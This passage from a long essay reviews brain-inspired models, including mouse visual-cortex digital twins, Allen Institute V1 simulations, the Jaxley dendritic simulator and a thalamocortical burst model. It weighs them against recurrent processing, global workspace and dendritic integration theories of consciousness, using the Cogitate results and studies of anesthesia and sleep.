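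The model learned to sort dot patterns into two categories, a task that macaques had performed in an earlier experiment. At first the acetylcholine cells added some randomness to its choices, so it tried different answers. As it learned, connections from the cortex and striatum grew stronger and suppressed these cells, which made its choices more consistent. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animal learning, enables new discovery* reports that the model learned with almost the same erratic progress as the animals.

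Rhythmic activity in the cortex and striatum became more synchronized with learning in both the model and the monkeys. This agreement is only a partly independent test because, according to Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning*, the researchers had revised their designs to respect constraints seen in real brains, including the way rhythms synchronize neurons.

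The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the activity of about 20 percent of the model's neurons predicted wrong answers. They at first took this for a quirk of the model, then found similar neurons in the macaque recordings, where nobody had noticed them. One of the researchers explains in Big Think's *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that these neurons kept getting stronger in both the model and the monkeys, even as performance improved.

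This is better evidence for the model than the synchronized rhythms are, because no one could have adjusted the model to reproduce neurons that no one knew about. It doesn't confirm every part of the circuit, because many networks that learn by letting two answers compete might keep some neurons that favor the losing answer. Training several different circuits on the same task would test this.

### The mouse wiring diagram

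Researchers now have both wiring and recordings from one piece of mouse cortex. The electron-microscope map discussed earlier comes from MICrONS, a project of the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton. *BioNIC* (2026) reports that the map contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before the mapping, experimenters recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 excitatory neurons in the same mouse, according to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026).

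*BioNIC* uses the data to design an artificial network that classifies images, and *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* uses the data to design recurrent networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* summarizes work on recurrent networks that draws on nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons whose positions, connections and activity are known. The measured wiring determined the networks' initial weights and the positions of their units. After training, these networks did better on decision tasks than networks without the biological information.

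The results suggest that cortical wiring is a useful starting point for learning. They are much weaker evidence that the networks work like the mouse's cortex. Initial weights can change during training, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues kept the fly's connections fixed. A network can also do well on a decision task even if none of its units responds to films as the corresponding neuron did.

Repeating the fly study in the mouse would be difficult. Mouse cortex has no identical columns from which to complete a partial map, and many fibers enter or leave the mapped piece of tissue. Automatic tracing also makes mistakes that people have to correct. The right task for training the network is unclear, since V1 contributes to nearly everything a mouse does with its eyes.

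### Gradient descent for neurons with dendrites

Neither the fly model nor Chen and colleagues' V1 model includes branching dendrites. Neurons with dendrites have many more unknown values, and the genetic algorithms usually used to find them become impractical for thousands of values. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) presented *Jaxley*, a simulator that can train such neurons by gradient descent.

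Gradient descent adjusts each value according to how a slight change in it would alter the error. The single compartment described earlier has a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a voltage 5 millivolts above rest. If its leak conductance were 1 nanosiemens higher, an extra 5 picoamperes would leak out, and after one step of 0.1 milliseconds the voltage would be 0.0025 millivolts lower. Jaxley computes effects like this for every step and combines them, working backwards from the final error. One backward pass gives the effect of every value in the model on that error.

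Deistler and colleagues built a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with 3.2 million adjustable values. Simulating 200 milliseconds of activity took 21 seconds, and computing the effect of all the values took 144 seconds. Changing the values one at a time and rerunning the simulation each time would have taken more than two years.

They also trained a model on recordings from a mouse's retina, and this model comes close to combining a digital twin with a biophysical simulation. It includes a ganglion cell, the type of neuron that sends signals from the eye to the brain, with its full branching shape and six kinds of ion channel. Simpler units represent the cells that feed it. They used Jaxley to fit 287 synaptic values and 320 values for the cell itself to 15,000 pairs of checkerboard pictures and calcium signals recorded in the dendrites.

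The model's predictions for new pictures had an average raw correlation of only 0.25 with the recordings, though the correlation was positive at 146 of 147 recording sites. When Deistler and colleagues stimulated one branch of the trained model, the calcium signal stayed near that branch, as it does in real cells. With little training data, the model also predicted new responses better than an ordinary neural network, presumably because its anatomy ruled out many wrong solutions.

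Training a detailed model doesn't guarantee that its values are right. In another test, Deistler and colleagues simulated a layer 5 pyramidal cell with 1,390 adjustable values and supplied the voltage in every branch, far more than experimenters usually have. The model trained by gradient descent reproduced the voltages closely, but the data left the density of some channels in parts of the dendrites uncertain.

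They also trained a network with 64 detailed neurons in its middle layer to recognize handwritten digits, and it reached 94.2 percent accuracy. The overall range of its values hardly changed during training. Yet when they reset some groups of values to their starting levels, accuracy fell, in some cases to chance. They concluded that a simulation built only from average measurements may be unable to perform tasks. That concern applies to the simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku.

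### A deep network in place of one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) went in the opposite direction. They trained a temporal convolutional network, a deep network that slides filters over the recent history of its inputs, to reproduce the behavior of a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The network received the times at which spikes arrived at each synapse and predicted when the cell would fire.

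An accurate copy needed seven layers of 128 units each, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives a range of five to eight layers. The copy worked at one-millisecond resolution and remained accurate for inputs very different from its training inputs. Copying an integrate-and-fire neuron took only one hidden unit.

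Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that pass current only if transmitter has arrived and the voltage in that part of the dendrite is already raised. Several inputs to the same branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the whole cell. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated neuron and trained a new network, one hidden layer was enough, according to *Paper of the month* (2021) from ELSC, their brain research center in Jerusalem.

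*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared simulated human and rat cells from the upper layers of cortex and found that networks of every depth predicted the human cell less accurately. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to one without. This measure can overstate a network's accuracy when spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a network that detects 90 percent of the spikes and wrongly predicts a spike in 1 percent of the other milliseconds still produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

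The deep network reproduces the cell's behavior but has no dendrites. Its units and weights don't represent individual branches or channel densities. A researcher can remove the NMDA receptors from the detailed simulation by setting their conductance to zero. The deep network has no such value, so the experiment required training a new network. The deep network also copies a simulation rather than a living cell, so it is only as accurate as that simulation.

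The following table starts with the twin and ends with the V1 simulation before any training by gradient descent.

| Model | Fixed by biology | Learned | Matched or tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' twin | Geometry of the eye and screen | Visual features and each neuron's readout | Activity of individual mouse neurons |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' single-cell network | Nothing inside the cell | All weights | Spikes of one simulated pyramidal cell |
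| *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* | Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, spikes | Connections between the model neurons | Recordings and the effects of silencing cells |
| MICrONS-based recurrent networks | Initial weights and positions of units | Final weights | Decision tasks |
| Deistler and colleagues' retina model | Shape of the ganglion cell, types of channel | Channel densities and synaptic strengths | Calcium signals in dendrites |
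| Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model | Connections, synapse counts and signs | 734 values shared within cell types | Responses of cell types in 26 studies |
| Chen and colleagues' V1 | Cell models, wiring rules and signs | Synaptic strengths | Five tasks and overall statistics of activity |
| Pathak and colleagues' circuit | Small circuits and the links between regions | Connections that change during the task | Learning, rhythms and error-predicting neurons in macaques |
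| Allen Institute's 2020 V1 | Cell models, wiring rules and initial strengths | Nothing by gradient descent; modelers tuned it by hand | Firing rates, selectivity and currents |

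## Does either model have the feedback that recurrent processing and workspace theories require?

Two of the five theories depend on feedback, meaning signals that return to where they came from. Recurrent processing theory concerns feedback within sensory cortex, while global neuronal workspace theory concerns an exchange that also involves the front of the brain. For both theories, it matters whether a model's connections form loops and what signals those loops carry.

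### The sweep forward and the signals that return

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme based recurrent processing theory largely on the timing of responses in visual cortex. When a picture appears, signals pass from area to area in a fast feedforward sweep, and neurons extract features such as edges. According to Lamme, this isn't enough for conscious perception. If the picture is strong or salient enough, later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. This exchange organizes the scene, separating objects from their background, and Lamme holds that it also makes the perception conscious.

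*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes recordings in which Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema observed these stages in single neurons. Awake monkeys saw a square patch of lines on a background of lines at the opposite angle. About 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, neurons in V1 responded to the angle of the lines. About 40 milliseconds later the same neurons responded to the edges of the square, and after another 40 they distinguished the square itself from the background, an effect called figure-ground modulation. When experimenters removed the later visual areas, figure-ground modulation disappeared but the two earlier responses remained.

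Butlin, Long and colleagues review the evidence from people in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In masking experiments, a second picture follows the first so quickly that people don't see the first, although it can still speed up their response to something related. These results, and those of experiments that disrupt visual cortex with magnetic pulses, suggest that feedforward activity in V1 is not sufficient for conscious vision. Unlike the workspace theory, Lamme's theory doesn't require the prefrontal cortex to take part.

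### Silencing V1 after its first response

Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, tested whether mice need the late part of the V1 response to find a patterned figure on a patterned background. The mice licked a spout on the same side as the figure to get a drop of water or milk. The figure differed from the background in the angle or alignment of its stripes, or in texture. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, which reanalyzes the data, explains that the patch of screen to which a recorded neuron responds looked identical whether it belonged to the figure or to the background. Any difference in the neuron's activity therefore had to come from the rest of the picture.

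The researchers used light to silence V1 in mice only after it had passed its first response on to other areas. According to Medical Xpress' *Feedback activity in the visual cortex is necessary* (2021), the mice could still detect simple stimuli, but not figures on a complex background. When the researchers silenced higher visual areas instead, figure-ground modulation in V1 became weaker. Figures excited inhibitory neurons called VIP cells and suppressed another class of inhibitory neuron, which left the pyramidal cells freer to fire. Silencing the VIP cells reduced the modulation.

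A later study, *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1*, used gray disks on various backgrounds. The responses that depended on context began late and were strongest in the layers of V1 that receive feedback. They were also stronger when the disk looked like an object in front of the background than when it looked like a hole.

These results are good evidence that returning signals help a mouse find a figure, but they are much weaker evidence about what the mouse experiences. A mouse that licks the wrong spout may have seen a field of stripes with no figure in it, which would still be a visual experience. A mouse that detects a simple stimulus while its late V1 response is silenced may or may not be conscious of it, and the mouse can't describe its experience to us. The silencing also doesn't remove all recurrent processing, because the higher areas can still exchange signals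 with each other.

How long a mouse needs V1 also depends on the task. In one simple discrimination task, mice needed only the first 80 milliseconds of V1's response. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, researchers silenced V1 either from the moment a picture changed or from 200 milliseconds later. Late silencing impaired performance only in sessions when the mice reacted slowly. Perhaps late activity matters because the animal is still deciding, not because its experience starts then.

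Mice may not separate figures from backgrounds as people do. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* tested figures that moved in the opposite direction to their background. Monkeys, mouse lemurs and people detected these figures regardless of texture, but mice did badly and memorized particular textures instead. A feedforward network could account for the mice's behavior and neural responses. The evidence from monkeys is more closely linked to experience, since figure-ground modulation in their V1 is stronger when a figure enters awareness. But this is a correlation, and greater attention to the figure also strengthens the modulation.

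### The loops in the twin's core

Wang and colleagues' twin contains loops, because the memory blocks in its core receive their own and each other's earlier outputs. Whether these loops provide the recurrence that Lamme's theory requires depends on how one reads the theory. Butlin and colleagues distinguish algorithmic recurrence, in which a program repeatedly applies the same operations to its earlier results, from implementational recurrence, in which signals return to the same physical component. Lamme told them that his theory could be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence.

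On that reading, the twin meets the requirement, but so would a small network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from the past week's, if it had the same type of memory block. Butlin and colleagues call algorithmic recurrence a weak condition that many AI systems already meet.

A stricter reading requires later areas to send signals back to earlier ones. The twin predicts the responses of neurons in V1 and in later areas such as LM, but its LM neurons send nothing to its V1 neurons. Kirchberger and colleagues found that silencing higher visual areas in mice weakens V1's response to a figure, but silencing those areas in the twin would not change its predicted V1 responses. More data wouldn't add this feedback, even if it made the twin's predictions perfect, because the feedback is missing from the design of the readout.

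OmniMouse, the larger twin, is a partial exception because it can take the recent activity of its neurons as input. If a researcher fed its predictions back in as the next input, the modeled neurons would affect one another through the correlations the network had learned. Those correlations need not follow the pathways between cortical areas.

Training might have led some of the loops in the core to compute what the higher areas send back to V1. Highlighting a figure would not be enough to show this, because a network can do that without feedback. Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010), in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, built a three-layer network of spiking neurons with only feedforward connections. It separated figures from backgrounds by surround inhibition, in which activity around a neuron's own patch of the picture suppresses its response.

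For example, suppose that a neuron's response is 10 minus 5 times the share of its surroundings that has the same stripes as its own patch. For a neuron in the middle of a small figure, that share might be 20 percent, giving a response of 10 − 1 = 9. For a neuron in the background, it might be 90 percent, giving 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. The response to the figure is therefore stronger without any feedback. If the suppression acts a few frames late, the difference appears after the first response, as it does in the animal.

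The filters in the twin's core could learn something similar, since each layer combines information from neighboring places. In mouse V1, stimuli outside a neuron's usual patch of the visual field can excite it, slowly and after a delay, and silencing the higher areas reduces this response. Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing*, attribute the effects of context in mouse visual cortex to the combination of feedforward and feedback input. A twin could predict all these effects correctly without a feedback route.

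The twin's training data also don't show the order of events clearly. The three stages that Lamme and Roelfsema saw in monkeys occur within about 80 milliseconds of each other, less than the time between two samples from Wang and colleagues' microscope. A twin could score well on such recordings without separating the first response from the returning signal. Wang and colleagues' test stimuli also included no figures on textured backgrounds, so their results don't show whether the twin reproduces figure-ground modulation.

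### Replayed feedback and real loops in the simulations

The recurrent connections in the Allen Institute's V1 simulations link model cells rather than abstract features. Supèr and colleagues note that researchers look for the basis of figure-ground perception both in connections like these, within an area, and in feedback from higher areas. Lamme's theory is mainly about feedback from higher areas.

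Rimehaug and colleagues added feedback from LM by replaying recorded spikes, so the simulated V1 receives feedback but cannot affect it. If a modeler silenced the simulated V1 halfway through its response, the same spikes would keep arriving, whereas in a mouse, LM would lose much of its input and change what it sent back.

Modelers can fix this by simulating LM as well. The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku connects its areas in this way, so activity in one area can alter another and return, which gives it the kind of structure that the strict reading requires. But these connections don't guarantee recurrent processing. In mice, anesthesia weakens responses driven by feedback more than those driven by feedforward input, even though it leaves the fibers in place. The Fugaku simulation has no published response to a picture, so there is no evidence yet that it produces a feedforward sweep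 followed by returning signals.

Lamme has also suggested that recurrent processing matters because it engages particular transmitters and receptors that help synapses change. Butlin and colleagues set this biological reading aside because it would rule out artificial consciousness from the start. The V1 simulations do not even model this synaptic change, since their synaptic strengths stay fixed throughout a run.

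### Ignition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others turned it into a theory about neurons. The theory holds that many specialized systems in the brain work in parallel without consciousness and compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, so someone who consciously sees a cup can name it, reach for it or remember it. The workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, especially in frontal and parietal cortex, at the front and upper back of the brain. On this theory, a perception is conscious when these neurons represent it and broadcast it to the other systems.

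Information enters the workspace through ignition, in which a small increase in a stimulus can trigger a sudden jump in activity that the neurons then sustain by exciting one another. For example, a group of neurons might become active when its total input exceeds 10 and, once active, send itself an extra input of 8. A stimulus of 9 would leave the group silent, but a stimulus of 11 would activate it and raise its total input to 19. If the stimulus then faded to 4, the total would still be 12 and the group would stay active. It would stop only when the stimulus fell to 2 or less.

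Some of the supporting evidence comes from an experiment in which van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to report faint stimuli by moving their eyes. According to Butlin and colleagues, reported stimuli produced strong late activity in prefrontal cortex, while the signal from missed stimuli tended to die out between V1 and prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal activity also appeared when a monkey reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so it followed what the animal seemed to see rather than what was on the screen.

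### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate collaboration tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before collecting the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people, who saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 people, with MEG in 102, and with electrodes in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

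Some results favored the workspace theory. A program could distinguish faces from objects using recordings from electrodes in prefrontal cortex, with about 70 percent accuracy (guessing would give 50 percent), even when the pictures were irrelevant to the person's task. The information was present only briefly, around 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after a picture appeared. An exploratory analysis also found that activity in prefrontal cortex and in areas selective for faces or objects rose and fell together at about the predicted time, though the measure chosen in advance did not show this.

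Other results went against workspace theory. Its supporters had predicted one ignition when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because both events change what a person experiences. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern. The direction a face was looking was easy to read from electrodes at the back of the brain (about 95 percent accuracy) but not from prefrontal electrodes, although people plainly saw which way the face was looking. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that prefrontal cortex may broadcast only part of what people experience, such as categories.

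The study challenges the proposed location and timing of the workspace more than the idea of a workspace. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could place the workspace elsewhere in the brain and keep the rest of the theory. Participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones, and much of the evidence for ignition comes from that comparison. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that supporters of the theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

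The collaboration did not set out to test recurrent processing theory, and its results for that theory were mixed. Visual areas held information about a picture's category for as long as it was on the screen, which fits a theory that places conscious vision there. But only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that lasted as long as the picture. The evidence for both theories is far from settled, so meeting either one's conditions would not establish that a model is conscious.

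### What a visual cortex lacks for a workspace

A model of visual cortex alone has little chance of satisfying workspace theory. Wang and colleagues' twin covers only visual areas and was trained on recordings from mice that watched passively, so it has no systems for memory or decision that could use a broadcast. Its predicted neurons also cannot sustain their own activity. The V1 simulations do have neurons that excite one another, but V1 is only one of the specialized systems that a workspace would connect, so even a perfect copy of it would lack the rest.

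Recurrent processing theory is more favorable to a model of visual cortex, but perhaps not by much. Butlin and colleagues point out that it may be a theory of vision only, which leaves open what else is needed before visual activity becomes conscious. They doubt that visual areas kept active in a dish would be enough. A similar doubt applies to a simulated V1 that receives random background input in place of the rest of the brain.

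The Fugaku simulation includes the frontal areas and the long-range connections, but its builders have not reported ignition. Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux produced ignition in a simulation in 2003, using a much smaller network of spiking neurons built for the purpose. To look for it in the whole-cortex simulation, modelers would have to present stimuli of gradually increasing strength and check whether frontal activity jumps at some point and outlasts the stimulus. The public version of the software would first need a way to feed images into the model.

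A jump alone would not be convincing, because a badly tuned network can also burst into lasting activity. The frontal activity would also have to carry enough information for a program to identify which picture the model had received, and that information would have to change how other areas respond.

Modelers may soon have better data for comparison. The human study included no recordings of single neurons, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. If ignition has a recognizable form in the mouse, researchers will know what to look for in a simulated mouse cortex.

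### Scoring the models by indicators

Butlin and colleagues propose a way to assess a system without first deciding which theory is right. They assume computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and derive 14 "indicator properties" from several theories. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness. The strength of its case depends on how closely it matches what each theory describes, how strong the evidence for that theory is, and how likely functionalism is to be true. They leave out integrated information theory because it is incompatible with functionalism.

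They prefer this method to tests of behavior because developers can train a system to imitate human behavior while it works in a completely different way. A digital twin raises the same problem with brain activity. Researchers trained it to reproduce recordings, so a brain-like response in its output is weak evidence that a brain-like process produced it. Researchers therefore have to look for the indicators in the twin's computation.

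Six of the indicators come from the two theories discussed here. My scoring of the existing models would be too generous if it counted wiring as function, so the table keeps the two apart:

| Indicator | Wang and colleagues' twin | Allen Institute's V1 | Whole-cortex simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recurrence in the systems that process input | Yes, in the core | Yes, between neurons | Yes, within and between areas |
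| Organized, integrated representation of a scene | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; no pictures as input |
| Several specialized systems working in parallel | Weakly | No, a single area | Areas present, specialized work not shown |
| Workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention | No | No | Not shown |
| Broadcast from the workspace to all systems | No | No | Connections present, broadcast not shown |
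| Attention that depends on the system's current state and can query the systems in turn | No | No | Not shown |

The twin's modules for eye position and for the animal's state do separate jobs, so it weakly meets the requirement for specialized systems. Its core is not a workspace, because a workspace must have less capacity than the systems that feed it, so that they compete for room, and the core has most of the network's capacity. The core also sends nothing back to the other modules. The code that Wang and colleagues released uses the version with attention in the recurrent blocks, but this type of attention weighs parts of the data against one another and does not by itself create a bottleneck.

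Researchers could test whether the twin represents an organized scene by showing it figures on textured backgrounds and checking whether a simple classifier can identify from the core's features which places belong to the figure. Lima and colleagues did much the same for the angle of stripes. A positive result would count in the twin's favor under the algorithmic reading of Lamme's theory, even though the twin has no pathway from LM to V1.

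Farisco, Changeux and colleagues object to selecting parts of theories and applying them to machines. They would start from mechanisms that neuroscientists have established in the brain and ask what hardware or algorithms could perform the same functions. The twin and the whole-cortex simulation score the same on the first indicator because it requires only a loop, but they could differ under this approach. If the relevant mechanism is an exchange between particular areas, the simulation has the necessary connections but must still be shown to produce the activity, whereas the twin could predict every neuron's activity perfectly without having the exchange.

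## Does either model have the dendritic and thalamic mechanisms tied to consciousness?

Recurrent processing and workspace theories depend on feedback connections, many of which end on the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells. Dendritic integration theory, which Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum set out in 2020, is about what happens to a signal after it arrives there. A signal that fades before it reaches the cell body has no effect on the cell's firing, so a model could contain every connection between areas and still lack what this theory requires.

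### From the tip of the dendrite to the cell body

The theory concerns the large pyramidal cells of layer 5, which carry much of the cortex's output to the thalamus, the brainstem and other cortical areas. Sensory signals reach these cells mostly near the cell body. Their apical dendrites branch in layer 1, just below the brain's surface, where most input comes from higher cortical areas and the thalamus. This input provides context, such as what the animal expects.

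Suzuki and Aru (2025) explain in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* that apical dendrites amplify input to their tips in two stages. If the dendrites only passed current along, this input would have less effect than input anywhere else on the cell. First, when several synapses on a thin branch are active together, their NMDA receptors open and produce a local surge of voltage called an NMDA spike. One NMDA spike seldom makes the cell fire. Second, if several branches produce NMDA spikes at about the same time, the spikes open calcium channels concentrated where the apical dendrite first divides. This produces a calcium spike, a much larger event that makes the cell body fire a rapid burst.

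A calcium spike is easier to trigger just after the cell has fired, because an ordinary spike also travels back up the dendrite and raises the voltage there. A layer 5 cell therefore tends to fire a burst when sensory and contextual inputs arrive close together.

Aru, Suzuki and Larkum tie consciousness to how reliably activity in a neuron's apical dendrite reaches the cell body and makes it fire. This coupling depends on metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine, which start chemical reactions that change how the dendrite's channels behave. The receptors pass no current themselves.

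Coupling also depends on higher-order thalamus, the parts of the thalamus that get their main input from the cortex instead of the sense organs. One such region, POm, is part of the whisker system in mice and rats. According to *Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability*, input from POm raises the voltage of pyramidal cells' dendrites and acts on potassium channels that would otherwise stop a local event from spreading.

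Layer 5 cells send signals back to higher-order thalamus, completing a loop. Activity can circulate between cortex and thalamus and spread widely when the cells are internally coupled, but uncoupling breaks the loop inside each cell. *Dendritic Integration Theory* (Bachmann et al., 2020) presents this as an account of both the state of consciousness (whether someone is conscious) and its content (what they are conscious of).

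For example, suppose a whisker is touched ten times, with context present each time. Each touch makes a layer 5 cell fire one spike, or a burst of three if the context gets through to the cell body. If it gets through with a probability of 0.8, the cell fires 8 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 26 spikes on average. If the probability falls to 0.1, the cell fires 1 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 on average, close to the 10 it would fire without context. The cell still responds to touch, but context hardly changes its response. According to the theory, this happens across the cortex when an animal loses consciousness.

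### Stimulating the dendrite under anesthesia

Suzuki and Larkum tested part of this idea in mice in 2020. They used an optical probe to stimulate only the tips of the apical dendrites with light, imitating the arrival of feedback, and recorded voltage changes along the length of the dendrites. In awake mice, the light quickly made layer 5 cells fire. Under anesthesia, the activity faded on its way down, and the cells fired few spikes or none. The result was the same with isoflurane, urethane and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine.

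Because the light supplied the input directly, a shortage of feedback can't explain the result, though it might explain some other findings. For example, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that anesthesia greatly reduced calcium signals in layer 5 dendrites relative to signals in the same neurons' cell bodies, but this could be because less input was reaching the dendrites.

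But anesthetics also change much else in the brain, and any of these changes might cause the loss of consciousness. In *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting*, POm cells fired 13.2 times a second in sedated animals but only once a second under isoflurane. Feedforward signals change as well. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes how high concentrations of isoflurane shorten the response of a rat's primary thalamus to whisker movement.

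It is also hard to tell which change causes which. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* cites evidence that silencing POm with a drug is enough to decouple layer 5 cells. An anesthetic might therefore silence the thalamus first, and decoupling might be only one of the consequences.

The timing of decoupling gives the theory better support. Suzuki and Aru cite an experiment in which layer 5 cells across the cortex began to fire in synchrony under anesthesia, out of step with their own apical dendrites. The change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness, occurred with different anesthetics and appeared in no other type of cell. But they also acknowledge that cats and rats without a cortex behave like intact animals, with minor exceptions, which challenges any theory based on the cortex.

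*Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (Bast, Guest and colleagues, 2025) suggests that anesthesia doesn't silence the whole apical dendrite. The researchers recorded layer 5 cells in rats anesthetized with urethane while puffs of air moved the whiskers. Their simulations of these cells produced calcium spikes in about 3 percent of trials. The spikes were similar in size and duration to those that other researchers had recorded in anesthetized rats. They depended on input from the primary thalamus that arrives close to the calcium channels, well below the dendrite tips that Suzuki and Larkum stimulated, so the two results are compatible.

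### Decoupling in sleep

Researchers can test the theory without drugs by studying sleep. Suzuki and Aru report signs of decoupling in non-REM sleep, when people are often unconscious. During brief rhythms called spindles, the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells followed the rhythm, but the cell bodies did not.

The latest result is harder for the theory to explain. Seignette et al. (2026), in *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states*, found that calcium activity in the apical dendrites of mouse touch cortex fell during REM sleep, while the cell bodies fired at least as much as before. People woken from REM sleep often report vivid dreams. If human cells behave in the same way, people are often conscious while their dendrites and cell bodies are decoupled, and coupling may be needed only for perceiving the outside world.

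This evidence is preliminary, since it comes from a conference abstract, and nobody knows what a mouse experiences in REM sleep. Lower dendritic activity doesn't prove that coupling has failed, because a dendrite that receives little input will be quiet even if it can still pass a signal to the cell body. Someone would have to repeat Suzuki and Larkum's stimulation in sleeping mice to find out whether coupling fails.

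### Do the dendrites affect what a mouse feels?

Takahashi and colleagues looked for a link between apical dendrites and perception in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016). They trained mice to lick when they felt a whisker move, and varied the strength of the movement around the weakest the mice could detect. As *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* describes, they imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells. For movements at this threshold, the dendritic signal predicted whether a mouse would respond.

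When the researchers then inhibited the dendrites with a drug, the mice detected fewer whisker movements. Exciting the dendrites with light made the mice detect more, but they also licked more often when nothing had moved the whisker. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* suggests that these mice felt an illusory touch.

A shift in the mice's readiness to lick could produce the same results. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, gave mice one spout for "yes" and another for "no", so they had to answer on every trial. When the researchers silenced the touch cortex that receives the whisker's signal, six mice answered "yes" less often, even when there was no touch. Their detection threshold rose, but their sensitivity to differences in the strength of the touch did not reliably change.

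Nam and colleagues described the answers with a curve whose threshold is

threshold = −b / s

Here b is the bias towards "yes", and s is the sensitivity to the strength of the touch. If b is −2 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 4. If b falls by 1.14, the median change in the experiment, the threshold rises to 6.28 with no change in sensitivity. Silencing touch cortex on the opposite side lowered the threshold, and silencing both sides removed the bias. These results are hard to explain if silencing only made the touch feel weaker.

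The shift in bias depended on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct movement and receives input from touch cortex. Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, distinguished layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas from those that project below the cortex. Bursts in the cells that project below the cortex accompanied both correct detections and false alarms. Exciting the dendrites of these cells might therefore have pushed the mice towards licking without making them feel anything. Nam and colleagues did not manipulate dendrites, so this is only a possible explanation, but the two-spout task would test it well.

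The timing of the signals raises another doubt. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* cites recordings in which top-down input arrived too long after the sensory signal for the two to coincide as the burst mechanism requires. Bast and colleagues' simulations suggest a partial answer, because in them context that has already raised the dendrite's voltage before the touch can help trigger a calcium spike.

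*Apical amplification*, which proposes a related theory, acknowledges that direct evidence is extremely difficult to obtain because experimenters would need to record signals passing between different parts of a single neuron. There is good evidence that apical dendrites influence the output of layer 5 cells and the behavior of mice, but much weaker evidence that their coupling to the rest of the cell is necessary for experience.

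### A small model with the required parts

The simulation in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025) contains the main parts of the theory. It has 90 layer 5 cells, 90 inhibitory cells and ten higher-order thalamic cells. Each layer 5 cell has only two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the apical dendrite. A calcium spike in the dendrite can switch the cell body from single spikes to bursts, and thalamic input makes this switch more likely. The layer 5 cells excite the thalamic cells, which send signals back to the dendrites.

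The model reproduced the direction of Takahashi and colleagues' results. Exciting the dendrites lowered the detection threshold, while inhibiting either the dendrites or the thalamus raised it. Inhibiting the dendrites made calcium spikes harder to trigger, whereas inhibiting the thalamus mainly reduced the coupling. With the same values, the model also reproduced binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye is aware of first one and then the other.

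Whyte and colleagues counted a touch as detected when the number of spikes in the following second exceeded a criterion. The results can therefore be compared with a mouse's licking, but they don't show that anything in the model is aware of a touch. The model is still a useful standard for judging the twin and the larger simulations, because it has the circuit the theory describes.

### What a typical artificial neuron lacks

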